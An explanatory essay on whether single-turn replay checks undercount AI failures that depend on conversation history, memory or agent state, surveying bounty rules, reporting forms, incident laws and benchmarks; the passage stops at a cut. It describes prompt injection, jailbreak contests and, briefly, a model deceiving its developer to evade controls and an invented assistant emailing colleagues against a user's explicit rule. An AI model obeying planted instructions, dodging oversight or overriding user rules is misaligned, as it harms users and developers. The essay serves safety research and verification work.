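# Do single-turn reproduction standards undercount AI failures that depend on history, memory or agent state?

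## What it means to reproduce an AI failure

Companies build chatbots and agents on large language models, which are programs that continue text. A chatbot answers a person message by message. An agent also calls tools (programs that search, edit files or send email), reads what they return and chooses its next step. Both sometimes do things that their makers or users have forbidden. Whoever receives a report of such a failure usually tries to reproduce it, which means making it happen again.

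The simplest check is to send the user's last message in a fresh session and see whether the same bad answer appears. This works when the last message alone causes the failure, but it may miss a *stateful failure*, one whose probability depends on something besides the last prompt, such as earlier turns, stored memory, files or tool results. How many of these failures a check misses depends on how much of the *trajectory* it restores. The trajectory is the full ordered record of messages, model outputs, tool calls and their results in a conversation or agent run.

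### Why verifiers want reproduction

Reproducing a reported failure helps screen out fabricated and mistaken reports. A screenshot is easy to edit, and a reporter can mistake an ordinary answer for a dangerous one. Even a complete log is weak evidence on its own, because a developer can write both sides of a conversation and make an invented history look just like a real one. The example code in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on the Claude models, includes an assistant reply that the developer typed by hand. A failure that recurs on the live system is much harder to fake.

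Reproduction also lets engineers test a repair. Chawla and Koul (2026) write in *Chronicle* that reproducing a failure is often the hardest step in fixing it. Their tool records an agent's model and tool calls and turns an incident into a repeatable test. In one of their six incidents, an agent asked to make a trade of about $1,000 sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000, because it read the dollar amount as a number of shares. Their test replays the recorded model call but runs the trading tool live, so it fails on the faulty tool and passes on the repaired one. When they replayed every recorded result instead, the test failed on both versions because the repaired code never ran. Chawla and Koul simulated the model in all six incidents, so the experiment supports the method's logic but doesn't show how often it would reproduce failures with a live model.

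### What the model receives at each turn

A chat model keeps no memory of its own between turns. By default, an application using Anthropic's API sends the full conversation with every request. OpenAI also describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", though it offers stored conversations so that developers don't have to resend the history. At turn 30, the model processes turns 1 to 29 again, including its own replies, along with the new message. It uses all of this text to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

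Products also add a system prompt, which holds the company's standing instructions, before the first message. The application may insert notes from earlier chats, retrieved documents, tool descriptions and file contents. When the history grows too long, some products use *compaction*, which replaces the history with a shorter summary so that the run can continue.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, write the state of an agent as

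S = (G, C, M, Tools, E)

where G is the user's goal, C the conversation so far, M the memory and retrieved material, Tools the tools on offer, and E the environment, including files, databases and the clock. The model's output depends on S. The agent's software turns that output into an action, the environment returns a result, and both enter the state for the next round. An early difference can therefore grow with every step.

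A reproduction that keeps only the last message keeps one item of C. That may be enough for a self-contained question, but a message such as "yes, do that one" loses almost all its meaning. The reproduction also omits the user's earlier instructions, the facts that tools returned and whatever the model had already agreed to do. Let F be the failure, x the last message and h everything else the system had at that moment. The reporter's chance of seeing the failure was P(F | x, h). The single-turn check measures P(F | x) with h left empty, which can be zero for a stateful failure.

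### Four kinds of replay

In an invented case, a user asks an AI office assistant to arrange a team lunch. In turn 2 she tells it never to send email without asking her. The assistant then looks up restaurants, reads a calendar and saves a draft invitation in a file. In turn 30 she writes, "The invitation looks good now," and the assistant emails it to twelve colleagues without asking.

| Kind of replay | What the verifier supplies | What the system generates anew | The lunch case |
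|---|---|---|---|
| Final-prompt replay | The last user message, word for word, in a fresh session | The reply to it | The model reads praise for an invitation it has never seen |
| Full-history replay | The last message and the recorded earlier turns, including the model's own replies | The reply to the last message | The model reads the email rule and the whole discussion, then asks or sends |
| Rerun from the start | The original task | Every later step | The assistant plans a new lunch, perhaps by another route |
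| Recorded-prefix replay | Logged model and tool results up to a chosen step | Everything after that step | The agent resumes just before turn 30, with the draft in place |

Replaying only the final prompt cannot reproduce this failure. In a fresh session, the assistant will probably ask which invitation she means. Even if it sent an email, it would break no rule, because the session contains none.

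Replaying the full history makes a real test possible because it restores the rule about email, but it does not restore files or stored memory. It can also restore text that was no longer in the assistant's context when it failed. If the product compacted the conversation at turn 20 and the summary dropped the rule, the assistant reached turn 30 without it. A verifier who sends all thirty turns in full puts the rule back, and the failure may disappear. A reporter can also invent assistant turns and still draw a genuine failure from the model at the end. The verifier then knows that the model fails after this history, but not whether any user ever had that conversation.

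A rerun from the start is less vulnerable to that problem because the system has to produce its own history, but it may not reach the same state. The assistant may finish by turn 12 or suggest booking by telephone, and then the user's recorded messages no longer make sense. If the verifier enters only the task from turn 1, the rerun also lacks the rule from turn 2. Chawla and Koul argue that rerunning an agent rarely repeats its trajectory because model output varies, tools read data that has since changed, and retries alter how many times a step runs.

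Recorded-prefix replay uses logs to rebuild the same point in a run, so a verifier does not have to search for it. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) keeps the steps before a chosen point fixed, samples the next decision again from the same model and lets the agent continue. Shah repeats this many times and reports the share of bad outcomes with a confidence interval. In the lunch case, a verifier could resume just before the email, or just before turn 20 to see how often the summary omits the rule. However, a step that reads a clock or a database may behave differently on replay if the log holds only its visible input. The email tool also needs a harmless stand-in so that twelve colleagues do not get the invitation again.

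### Why a true report can fail to reproduce

A single-turn test can fail to reproduce an AI failure because it leaves out state that the failure needed, which is the complaint against single-turn standards. It can also fail because of random sampling, a changed model or product version, or hidden product state. Attributing all of these failed reproductions to the single-turn standard would overstate the undercount.

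Most products draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the likely tokens are favored. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a support agent with four possible next actions. It escalates a case to a human with probability 0.09 at temperature 0.5, 0.20 at temperature 1 and 0.26 at temperature 2. If escalating were the reported failure, a single replay at temperature 1 would miss it about four times in five, even with all state intact. A verifier learns more from the *reproduction rate*, the share of replays in which the failure recurs, than from one attempt.

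Hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where they should always choose the most probable token. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each on eight tasks, with temperature zero and a fixed seed. Accuracy on some tasks differed by 5 to 15% between the best and worst runs. On college mathematics, with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o reached the same answer in all ten runs for half of the questions, but no question produced identical text in all ten. A small Llama model run on the team's own hardware, without the usual speed optimizations, gave the same output every time, which suggests that the serving system caused the variation.

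Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why a model can answer the same prompt differently at temperature zero. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size changes with the load. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because the chip rounds as it goes, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text. The lab asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab replaced the chip routines with ones whose results do not depend on batch size,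 all 1,000 answers were identical.

This repeatability reduces speed. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request for deterministic output in a batch of eleven cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, describe a faster method that processes each prompt separately and pads the later batches to a fixed size. It raised throughput by 15 to 324% over the earlier approach, but it guarantees repeatable output only when the model weights, settings, hardware and software are identical.

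Answers can also vary without batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examined requests run one at a time and found that answers could change when the server reused stored computations for the opening part of a prompt. This matters for full-history replay because a live conversation may reach turn 30 with most of its history already computed, while a replay in a fresh session may compute all of it at once. The arithmetic may therefore differ even though the text is the same.

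Replaying a test at temperature zero can even hide a failure. If the product samples at a higher temperature and the bad action has a probability of one in five, a deterministic replay may return the harmless action every time. Some frontier models don't accept a temperature setting, as Shah points out, so an outside verifier may have to repeat the test and count how often the failure occurs.

Companies change their models and products between a failure and the attempt to reproduce it, sometimes unintentionally. In August and early September 2025, users complained of inconsistent answers from Claude. InfoQ (2025) reports that the inconsistency first looked like normal variation but was caused by three separate infrastructure bugs.

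A later fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how the causes can overlap. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic began clearing the model's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, which Anthropic said made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive". Engineers fixed it on April 10. A check in a fresh session would have missed the fault even before the fix, because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and after the fix even a perfect copy of an affected session would not have reproduced it. Anthropic's own tests also missed it, partly because it depended on stale sessions and because staff used different builds from the public, according to InfoQ (2026).

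A reporter can submit only what the product shows, which may not include all the context behind an answer. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot may draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. A list of sources can appear under an answer, but it may be incomplete, and shared links omit it. Even with memory off, OpenAI may still use limited safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations, which may well be the ones people report.

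System prompts cause a similar problem. For current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* contains one version of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search off. Other chats use unpublished versions. Updates to these prompts do not apply to the developer interface. A reporter who sees a failure in the app and tries to reproduce it through that interface, to get a cleaner record, changes the model's instructions without having seen either set in full.

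Compaction can hide state even from developers. OpenAI returns the compacted history as an encrypted item that it calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". In the lunch case, a developer could send that item back to the model but couldn't read it to check whether it contained the email rule. A better replay rule can recover earlier turns that the reporter has, but only the company can recover state it never showed.

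A verifier can separate some of these causes by replaying the final prompt alone and the full history, many times each, on the same product version. If the failure is clearly more common with the full history, the final prompt alone lacked state that the failure depends on. If it occurs at a similar low rate in both, sampling is the more likely reason an earlier attempt missed it. If it occurs in neither, the verifier cannot tell whether the product was repaired, the failure depends on hidden memory or is very rare, or the report was invented. The company's own logs are then the best evidence left.

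## What bounty programs, reporting forms and benchmarks ask for

The case against single-turn standards depends on someone having set one. Such a standard would most likely appear in the rules of bug bounties (programs in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws), the forms used to collect reports, or the benchmarks used to score models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mozilla's bounty program 0DIN publish rules, but none of those rules requires a verifier to send only the last message of a longer conversation. Most don't mention earlier turns, memory or files.

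Staff may still do this in private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complain that developers often use rubrics outsiders cannot see to grade reports of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The published rules therefore show what a reporter must supply, but not how a reviewer tests it.

### The clean-chat rule

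OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) comes closest to a single-turn standard. Entrants had to find "one universal jailbreaking prompt" that made the model answer five biological safety questions "from a clean chat". OpenAI had earlier set the same kind of challenge, with ten questions, in *Testing universal jailbreaks for biorisks in ChatGPT Agent* and *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025).

Under this rule, a failure from turn 40 of a real conversation was ineligible for the top prize. Reviewers did not remove the first 39 turns and then declare the report false. A clean chat is useful because it shows the judge that the submitted prompt produced the answer without help from earlier messages.

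The effect on a count of failures can still be much the same. Using the number of winning entries to measure how well the safeguards hold leaves out failures that need a history. The two earlier contests partly allowed for this by offering $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several prompts. Their wording leaves unclear whether those prompts could build on one another in a single conversation or had to work separately.

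### The 50% threshold

When OpenAI (2026) opened its public Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, it set a minimum reproduction rate for third-party prompt injection. In this kind of attack, an attacker plants instructions in text that someone else's agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The planted text must make the agent take a harmful action or leak sensitive information, and the behavior must be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". For other harmful actions by agents, OpenAI asks for evidence of plausible and material harm but gives no percentage.

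Prompt injection is a stateful failure. The user's last message may be a harmless request to summarize an inbox, with the attack arriving later in a malicious email returned by a tool call. Replaying the request without that email cannot reproduce the failure, so a reviewer who applies OpenAI's rule has to restore at least part of the environment.

The announcement does not define an attempt, and the definition can determine whether a failure meets the reproduction threshold. Suppose an agent opens a poisoned page in 40% of runs and obeys the planted text in 80% of those runs. Rerunning the task from the start gives a reproduction rate of 32%, which fails the threshold, while starting each attempt with the page already open gives 80%, which passes. Both rates are correct, but the first measures how often the whole task goes wrong and the second measures how often the agent obeys the planted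 text once the page is open.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the 50% requirement far too high. It argues that a vulnerability can do substantial damage even if it works in only one scenario, and that a terrorist group seeking help with a weapon would need only one successful jailbreak. For prompt injection, the number of people exposed also matters. If 10,000 agents read a page with planted instructions that work 5% of the time, about 500 will follow them.

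The argument for a reproduction threshold rests on what the program pays for. According to the rules in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, OpenAI wants to reward bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements", so each report must include clear steps for a remedy. If the original failure appeared once in 50 runs, engineers can hardly tell whether a repair worked by testing the new version ten times. Without some threshold, reporters could also resend a request until it happened to produce a bad answer, then submit that answer. These are good reasons to pay less for a rare failure or ask for more evidence of it, but weaker reasons to leave it out of a count of known failures.

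OpenAI's detailed rules are also more flexible than the figure suggests. As quoted in the forum post, they require issues to be "consistently reproducible" but also accept "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact". For such exploits, the researcher has to show that the result is not "a one-off fluke". An injection that works 20% of the time and empties a bank account might qualify under these rules despite falling below the threshold in the announcement. A stateful failure is harder to prove, because the researcher must rebuild the same state for every attempt and may not have access to all of it.

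OpenAI does not publish the reports it rejects or its reasons, so nobody outside the company can tell how many real failures the threshold has excluded. The highest reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, but the forum post lists only six rewarded reports and a recent average payout of $250, the program's minimum. The post's best guess is that the systems are already mostly robust, but it also suggests that few people may know of the program or that OpenAI may be keeping payouts down.

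### Why universal jailbreaks favor portable prompts

Anthropic's jailbreak contests require success on many questions. In Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, a jailbreak counts as universal if it can make the model answer a set number of specific harmful questions. Anthropic (2025) later described a universal jailbreak as a vulnerability that consistently gets past Claude's safety measures across many topics. OpenAI's biological contests also seek universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI (2026) kept that aim when it turned the contests into a permanent private program in July.

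| Target of the contest | Questions | Required start | Top prize for a universal jailbreak | Prize for answering every question another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, unreleased safeguards (August 2024) | A set number | Not stated | $15,000 | Not stated |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, public demo (February 2025) | 8 | Not stated | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, unreleased safeguards (May 2025) | Not stated | Not stated | $25,000 | Not stated |
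| ChatGPT agent | 10 | Clean chat | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| GPT-5 (September 2025) | 10 | Clean chat | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 5 | Clean chat | $25,000 | At OpenAI's discretion |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | A fixed challenge | Not stated | $50,000 | At OpenAI's discretion |

Under Anthropic's definitions, a universal jailbreak could be a script of thirty turns if it worked for each question in the set. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the goal more narrowly, as a technique that works "with a single input consistently". On either reading, the winning method has to keep working when the attacker swaps in another question.

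A failure that depends on one particular conversation history is rarely portable to other questions. Suppose a student spends an evening working on a real chemistry problem with a chatbot, and at turn 40 it reveals something it should have withheld. To pass an eight-question contest, the student would have to build a suitable history for each of the other seven subjects. Even if each history worked half the time, independently of the others, all eight would succeed together only once in 256 tries. A portable prompt avoids most of this difficulty, because whatever makes it work on one question tends to make it work on the next.

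Anthropic's February 2025 public demo shows that a successful attack can fall outside the definition of a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people tried to get past filters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and four obtained detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of the four methods universal. It considered another borderline because the entrant had fed in parts of one answer and substantially reworked the prompt for other questions. The other two did not meet the definition, and according to HackerOne, they used several individual jailbreaks. Anthropic still paid all four entrants, $55,000 in total.

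So a count of universal jailbreaks would record one clear success, while a count of entrants who defeated the filters on every question would record four. In an earlier test, 183 participants spent about 3,000 hours and found no single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions, but that result likewise doesn't show how often the model answered some of them. Neither published account reports whether any of these methods relied on a long conversation. The contests are good evidence that the rules favor portability, but they don't show that any of the entries that missed the top prize were stateful failures.

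Anthropic has reason to care about breadth, since someone planning an attack usually needs help with several steps. Its July 2026 draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks handles narrow failures more usefully. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth but can still receive a severity level. Reviewers may also raise the level for a sufficiently dangerous output, even if the technique is "narrow or unreliable". A failure tied to one history would probably score low on this scale, but it would still be recorded.

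### Reports that no one has to reproduce

Bounty programs exclude many jailbreaks by subject, before any replay rule applies. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty puts general jailbreaks out of scope, although the company runs private contests for certain harms. The May 2026 rules of Anthropic's security bounty also exclude jailbreaks and other problems with model content, which Anthropic asks people to report by email with enough detail to replicate the issue. The bounty does cover flaws in code and infrastructure, but it pays nothing for a report that lacks the detail needed to reproduce the flaw. That requirement comes from ordinary software security, where the steps to reproduce a bug normally include setting up the right files and accounts, so it does not exclude failures that depend on state.

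Google directs complaints about harmful answers to the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers a disclosure program the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They tried giving a reply a thumbs-down and labelling it unsafe, and they tried filling in a legal complaint. Neither option let them describe how they had obtained the reply, and neither came with a promise of a response. However, a thumbs-down is attached to a reply in its original conversation, so Google could in principle look up what came before it.

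Google's bounty covers some stateful failures. According to the forum post, it rewards attacks that manipulate another user's assistant through shared context, such as a calendar invitation, and its highest reward for an AI vulnerability is $20,000. 0DIN's *Program Scope* offers $5,000 for placing harmful material in the data that a model reads, and $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails. The page lists eligible models and prices but sets no rule about the number of turns or attempts, or the state of the system.

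These exclusions probably hide more jailbreaks than any replay rule does. But they apply equally to jailbreaks that take one prompt and those that need a long history, so they lower the total without necessarily distorting the proportion of each kind.

### What the forms collect

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little agreement about what a report should contain. One OpenAI form had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, had 53. The comparison covered replication instructions, supporting evidence and any outside software needed to reproduce the problem. It had no separate category for earlier turns, stored memory or the state of files, so it does not show how many of the 12 forms ask for them.

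Developers told the team they need to know the model's version and whether the person used the website, the developer interface or another company's product, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Without those details, a reviewer may test the model under the wrong system prompt, even with a full conversation log.

The team then built its own form, FLARE-AI, which can prepare one report for several companies, security bodies and incident databases. It requires six items: who is reporting, which system failed, what kind of flaw it is, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. The form can show a reporter up to 30 fields. The optional ones include steps to reproduce the problem, statistical evidence, files with descriptions, and a session identifier that a developer can use to find its logs. No listed field is specifically for conversation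 history, memory or environment. A reporter can describe these in free text or attach them, but a report can be complete without them.

The session identifier may be the most valuable of these fields for a stateful failure. The developer could use it to find the whole trajectory, including stored notes and tool results that the reporter never saw. Developers wanted something better than a text box for it, such as an automatically generated link. But only the company that holds the logs can use the identifier. An incident database that receives the same report would have only the description and whatever the reporter attached.

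Making a full log compulsory would also have a drawback. Security researchers warned the team that too many required fields would discourage people from reporting, while the organizations that receive reports wanted more detail. FLARE-AI compromised by requiring only a small core of fields. Some researchers asked to upload a working demonstration of the failure, which could preserve the environment without dozens of extra questions.

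FLARE-AI is too new to have affected many reports. It follows a report template in Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), which borrowed from software security to make flaws easier to reproduce. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre called the July release a demo and said only a few organizations were receiving reports through it.

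A form from the testing company test IO comes closer to recording a history. For longer conversations, testers must paste in all their prompts and may paste in the whole conversation. The prompts alone are not enough for a full-history replay, which also requires the model's replies.

### Laws on incident reporting

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, does not require developers to reproduce an incident before reporting it. The law gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly in plain language and say whether it involved internal use of the model. One qualifying event is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke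 it. Such an event could require a report even if it happened only once, late in a long agent run.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. In the version the legislature passed in June 2025, the 72 hours could start as soon as a developer had facts that supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. That is a lower standard of proof than a successful replay. But both laws require reports only for very serious events, so they cover few of the ordinary failures that users and researchers find.

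### Where single prompts are still the unit

Benchmarks come much closer to the single-turn standard than bounty rules do. HarmBench, a widely used 2024 collection of 510 harmful requests, and JailbreakBench, which has 100, test whether a model complies with each request. Researchers can apply different attacks to these requests, including attacks that take several turns, but the standard test item is one request in a fresh session. Some HarmBench items add background text, but no earlier conversation with the model.

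Companies' own tests can work in the same way. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreaking prompts to test its filters and found that the filters cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. That is a large improvement against those prompts, but it does not give the rate for conversations in which a user reaches the forbidden subject gradually. A reader could easily mistake 4.4% for a general failure rate.

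Newer benchmarks include more of the trajectory. Scale AI's Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, from 2024, contains 537 conversations in which people got past a model's defenses, and SafeDialBench, from 2025, has more than 4,000 multi-turn dialogues. For agents, AgentHarm gives the model one harmful request that takes several tool calls to carry out. AgentDojo hides attacks in the emails, documents and web pages that an agent reads while doing a legitimate task. Both agent benchmarks include files and tool results, but each test starts in a new environment, so neither covers an agent that stores a bad instruction and acts on it days later.

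## How many real failures a replay rule can miss

Without access to rejected reports, we can still use simple probability to show how many real failures a replay rule could miss and what that number depends on.

### A model with two probabilities

Let r be the chance that a reported failure recurs in one full-history replay, and q the chance that it recurs in one final-prompt replay. The two are equal unless earlier turns contribute to the failure. A failure in a multi-turn conversation may not depend on the earlier turns. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) found in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* that more than half of successful two-turn attacks scored just as well when only the last query was sent.

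Suppose a verifier runs n replays and accepts the report if the failure recurs in at least k of them. If the failure has probability p in each replay, the report passes with probability

A(p) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j replays out of n. For full-history replay p is r, and for final-prompt replay it is q. OpenAI's 50% threshold for prompt injection becomes a 5-of-10 rule if the reviewer makes ten attempts. Under that rule, the chance of passing climbs steeply in the middle of the range.

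| Chance of failure in one replay | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing a 5-of-10 rule | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 15% | 62% | 83% | 99% |

The formula assumes that replays are independent, but ten requests sent to the same server within a minute may not be. In *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021) ran the tests of 22,352 software projects 400 times to find "flaky" tests, which both pass and fail on unchanged code. Faults in the testing infrastructure caused 28% of the flaky tests, and these often failed on every run on one machine over a short period. The team therefore spread its runs over different machines and several hours, which would also be sensible when replaying AI failures.

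### An invented example

Imagine that a developer receives 100 genuine reports. In 40 of them the last message causes the failure by itself, with r = q = 0.8. The other 60 are stateful failures with r = 0.8 and q = 0.1. Under the 5-of-10 rule, the expected numbers of confirmed reports are

- full-history replay: 100 × 0.994 ≈ 99
- final-prompt replay: 40 × 0.994 + 60 × 0.002 ≈ 40

Final-prompt replay misses about 60 genuine failures, nearly all of them stateful, and full-history replay misses about one.

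The result depends on the invented inputs. If 10 of the 100 failures were stateful instead of 60, final-prompt replay would confirm about 89. If all 60 stateful failures had q = 0.5, it would confirm about 77. Estimating the undercount therefore requires knowing how common stateful failures are among the reports and how often the last message alone reproduces them.

### Threshold loss and state loss

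A failure with r = 0.3 passes the 5-of-10 rule only about 15% of the time, even if the verifier restores the history perfectly. The missed cases are a *threshold loss*, because the failure is real but too rare for the rule. A *state loss* is the additional loss from testing at rate q instead of r.

Rare failures can take many runs to observe even once. A failure with r = 0.05 needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of appearing at least once, because 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) applies the same formula to even rarer faults. In 1,000 runs, a one-in-1,000 fault has a 63% chance of appearing, and a one-in-10,000 fault has less than a 10% chance. The paper recommends few reruns for routine checks and many more before a release. A verifier could similarly reserve long tests for reports of severe harm.

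Some rules are stricter than 5 of 10. *AIFaultBench* (2026), a collection of bugs in AI software, counts a bug as reproduced only if all three runs match the report. The team fixed the random seeds first, so a real bug should recur nearly every time. With a chatbot that samples its answers, the same rule would reject about half of failures with r = 0.8.

Failures missed because of the threshold can easily be blamed on missing history. If 100 real failures each have r = 0.3 and q = 0.02, final-prompt replay under the 5-of-10 rule confirms almost none of them, but full-history replay confirms only about 15. The missing history therefore accounts for about 15 of the missed failures, and the threshold would exclude the other 85 or so even with the full history.

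State loss causes systematic rather than random error. JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part that "in replicate measurements remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". For replay rules, *systematic* means here that the loss falls on one class of failure and does not shrink with more replays. A single full-history replay misses a failure with r = 0.8 one time in five, but that error is mostly chance, since a 5-of-10 rule misses the same failure less than one time in 100. If the developer in the example moves to 50 of 100, final-prompt replay still confirms only 40 reports, because the extra runs measure q more precisely but bring the verifier no closer to r.

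Threshold loss can also persist with more replays, but it affects rare failures whether or not they depend on history. A verifier can reduce it by requiring fewer recurrences. If one recurrence in ten replays is enough, a failure with r = 0.3 passes 97% of the time. This change also reduces some state loss, since a failure with q = 0.1 then passes 65% of the time, but it doesn't help when q is zero, as in the lunch case.

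### When history makes a failure less likely

Earlier turns can also contain refusals or warnings that make the model more careful. Then q is above r, and replaying only the final prompt overstates the failure. If q = 0.6 and r = 0.4, the report passes the 5-of-10 rule 83% of the time with the final prompt alone and 37% of the time with the full history. The confirmation would still reflect a real failure on that prompt, but engineers would overestimate how often the model fails in the reported conversation.

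Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent nine models the same request in a fresh conversation and after a larger version that they usually refused. GPT-5.6 sol answered 58.8% of the time in a fresh conversation and 43.3% after the larger request. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 24.7% to 1.7%, but Claude Opus 5 rose from 29.3% to 65.8%. Even asking a harmless factual question first made all nine models less likely to answer. The requests asked for critical opinions about types of institution, so an answer was not necessarily a safety failure. Still, the experiment shows that the same kind of history can push r above q on one model and below it on another.

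In ordinary software, too, running a test alone can either hide a failure or make it permanent. Among the tests that Gruber and colleagues found to depend on running order, 3,168 always passed when run alone, because they failed only after another test had changed something they shared. Another 738 always failed when run alone, because they needed an earlier test to set something up. Running tests alone therefore hid about four failures for every one it made permanent. The ratio may be quite different for language models, but counting only the hidden failures would exaggerate the net undercount.

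### What the extra confirmations cost

So far every report in the example has been genuine, which favors the rule that confirms the most reports. Real inboxes also contain invented ones. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) points out that good writing used to be a sign of careful analysis, but people can now generate reports that look right and may describe no real flaw.

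Full-history replay gives a dishonest reporter more ways to manipulate the result, because a made-up history may lead the model into a real failure. But on Anthropic's newer models, the reporter cannot write the opening of the final reply, so the model must still produce the whole bad answer itself.

Suppose the example also includes 100 invented reports. For 20 of them, a made-up history makes the model fail in 60% of replays, while for the other 80 it fails in 5%. When only the final prompt is replayed, the model fails 5% of the time for all 100.

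| Recurrences required in ten replays | Full history: genuine reports confirmed | Full history: invented reports confirmed | Final prompt: genuine reports confirmed | Final prompt: invented reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 52 | 79 | 40 |
| 5 | 99 | 17 | 40 | 0 |
| 8 | 68 | 3 | 27 | 0 |

At 5 of 10, restoring the history recovers about 60 genuine failures but adds 17 false confirmations. That is worthwhile unless a false confirmation is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a missed failure. With 1,000 invented reports in the same proportions, there would be 167 false confirmations, and restoring the history would be worthwhile only if a missed failure were nearly three times as bad as a false confirmation.

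In the table's example, the 8-of-10 rule with full history confirms 68 genuine reports and 3 invented ones, while final-prompt replay at 5 of 10 confirms 40 genuine reports and no invented ones. A verifier worried about fabrication can do better in this case by raising the threshold than by discarding the history.

How much a false confirmation matters depends on the purpose. An engineer may find it useful to learn that a made-up history makes the model fail, but it would be an error to include that report in a count of incidents that happened to users.

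### Why the true undercount is unknown

Measuring how many real failures a replay rule misses requires a set of reports that someone has confirmed without using that rule. No such set exists for AI failures in general. Longpre and colleagues found that reporting systems often keep their data separate from one another, and rejected reports may never be reviewed again.

A bounty program that investigates only the reports it managed to reproduce gets a biased picture of how accurate its replay test is. Medical statisticians call a similar problem verification bias. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives the example of an exercise test for heart disease. Some patients who test positive go on to a definitive examination, but very few who test negative do, so estimates of the test's accuracy based on the verified cases are biased.

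In one study of ordinary software, the share of non-reproducible bug reports that described real bugs could be about 2% or close to half, depending on what evidence one accepts. *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports* (Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah, 2014) examined 188,319 bug reports from six projects. Developers had marked 17% as non-reproducible at some point, and later marked only 3% of those as fixed. The team inspected 120 of the fixed reports and found that developers had really reproduced and repaired 66%, suggesting that about 2% of the reports marked non-reproducible later proved genuine. But in a separate sample of 1,643 non-reproducible reports, the team attributed 45% to bugs that other repairs had probably already removed, and many of those reports must have been accurate when people filed them.

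Developers often stop investigating a bug they can't reproduce before they find out whether it is real. *Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?* (Rahman, Khomh and Castelluccio, 2021) studied how 13 professional developers handle reports of such bugs and found that the developers either close the reports or ask for more information.

A case that fails to reproduce at first may reproduce with more effort. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a system that simulates reported incidents involving agents. Five models at first failed to reproduce 51 of 108 cases. ROGUE-AI reproduced 39 of those 51 after diagnosing the failed attempts and trying again. Older or weaker models accounted for 23 of the recoveries, and only 3 came from giving the agent more turns. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence against a report, but missing history may explain only a small share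 of failed reproductions. A successful simulation also does not prove that the original incident happened.

### A paired audit

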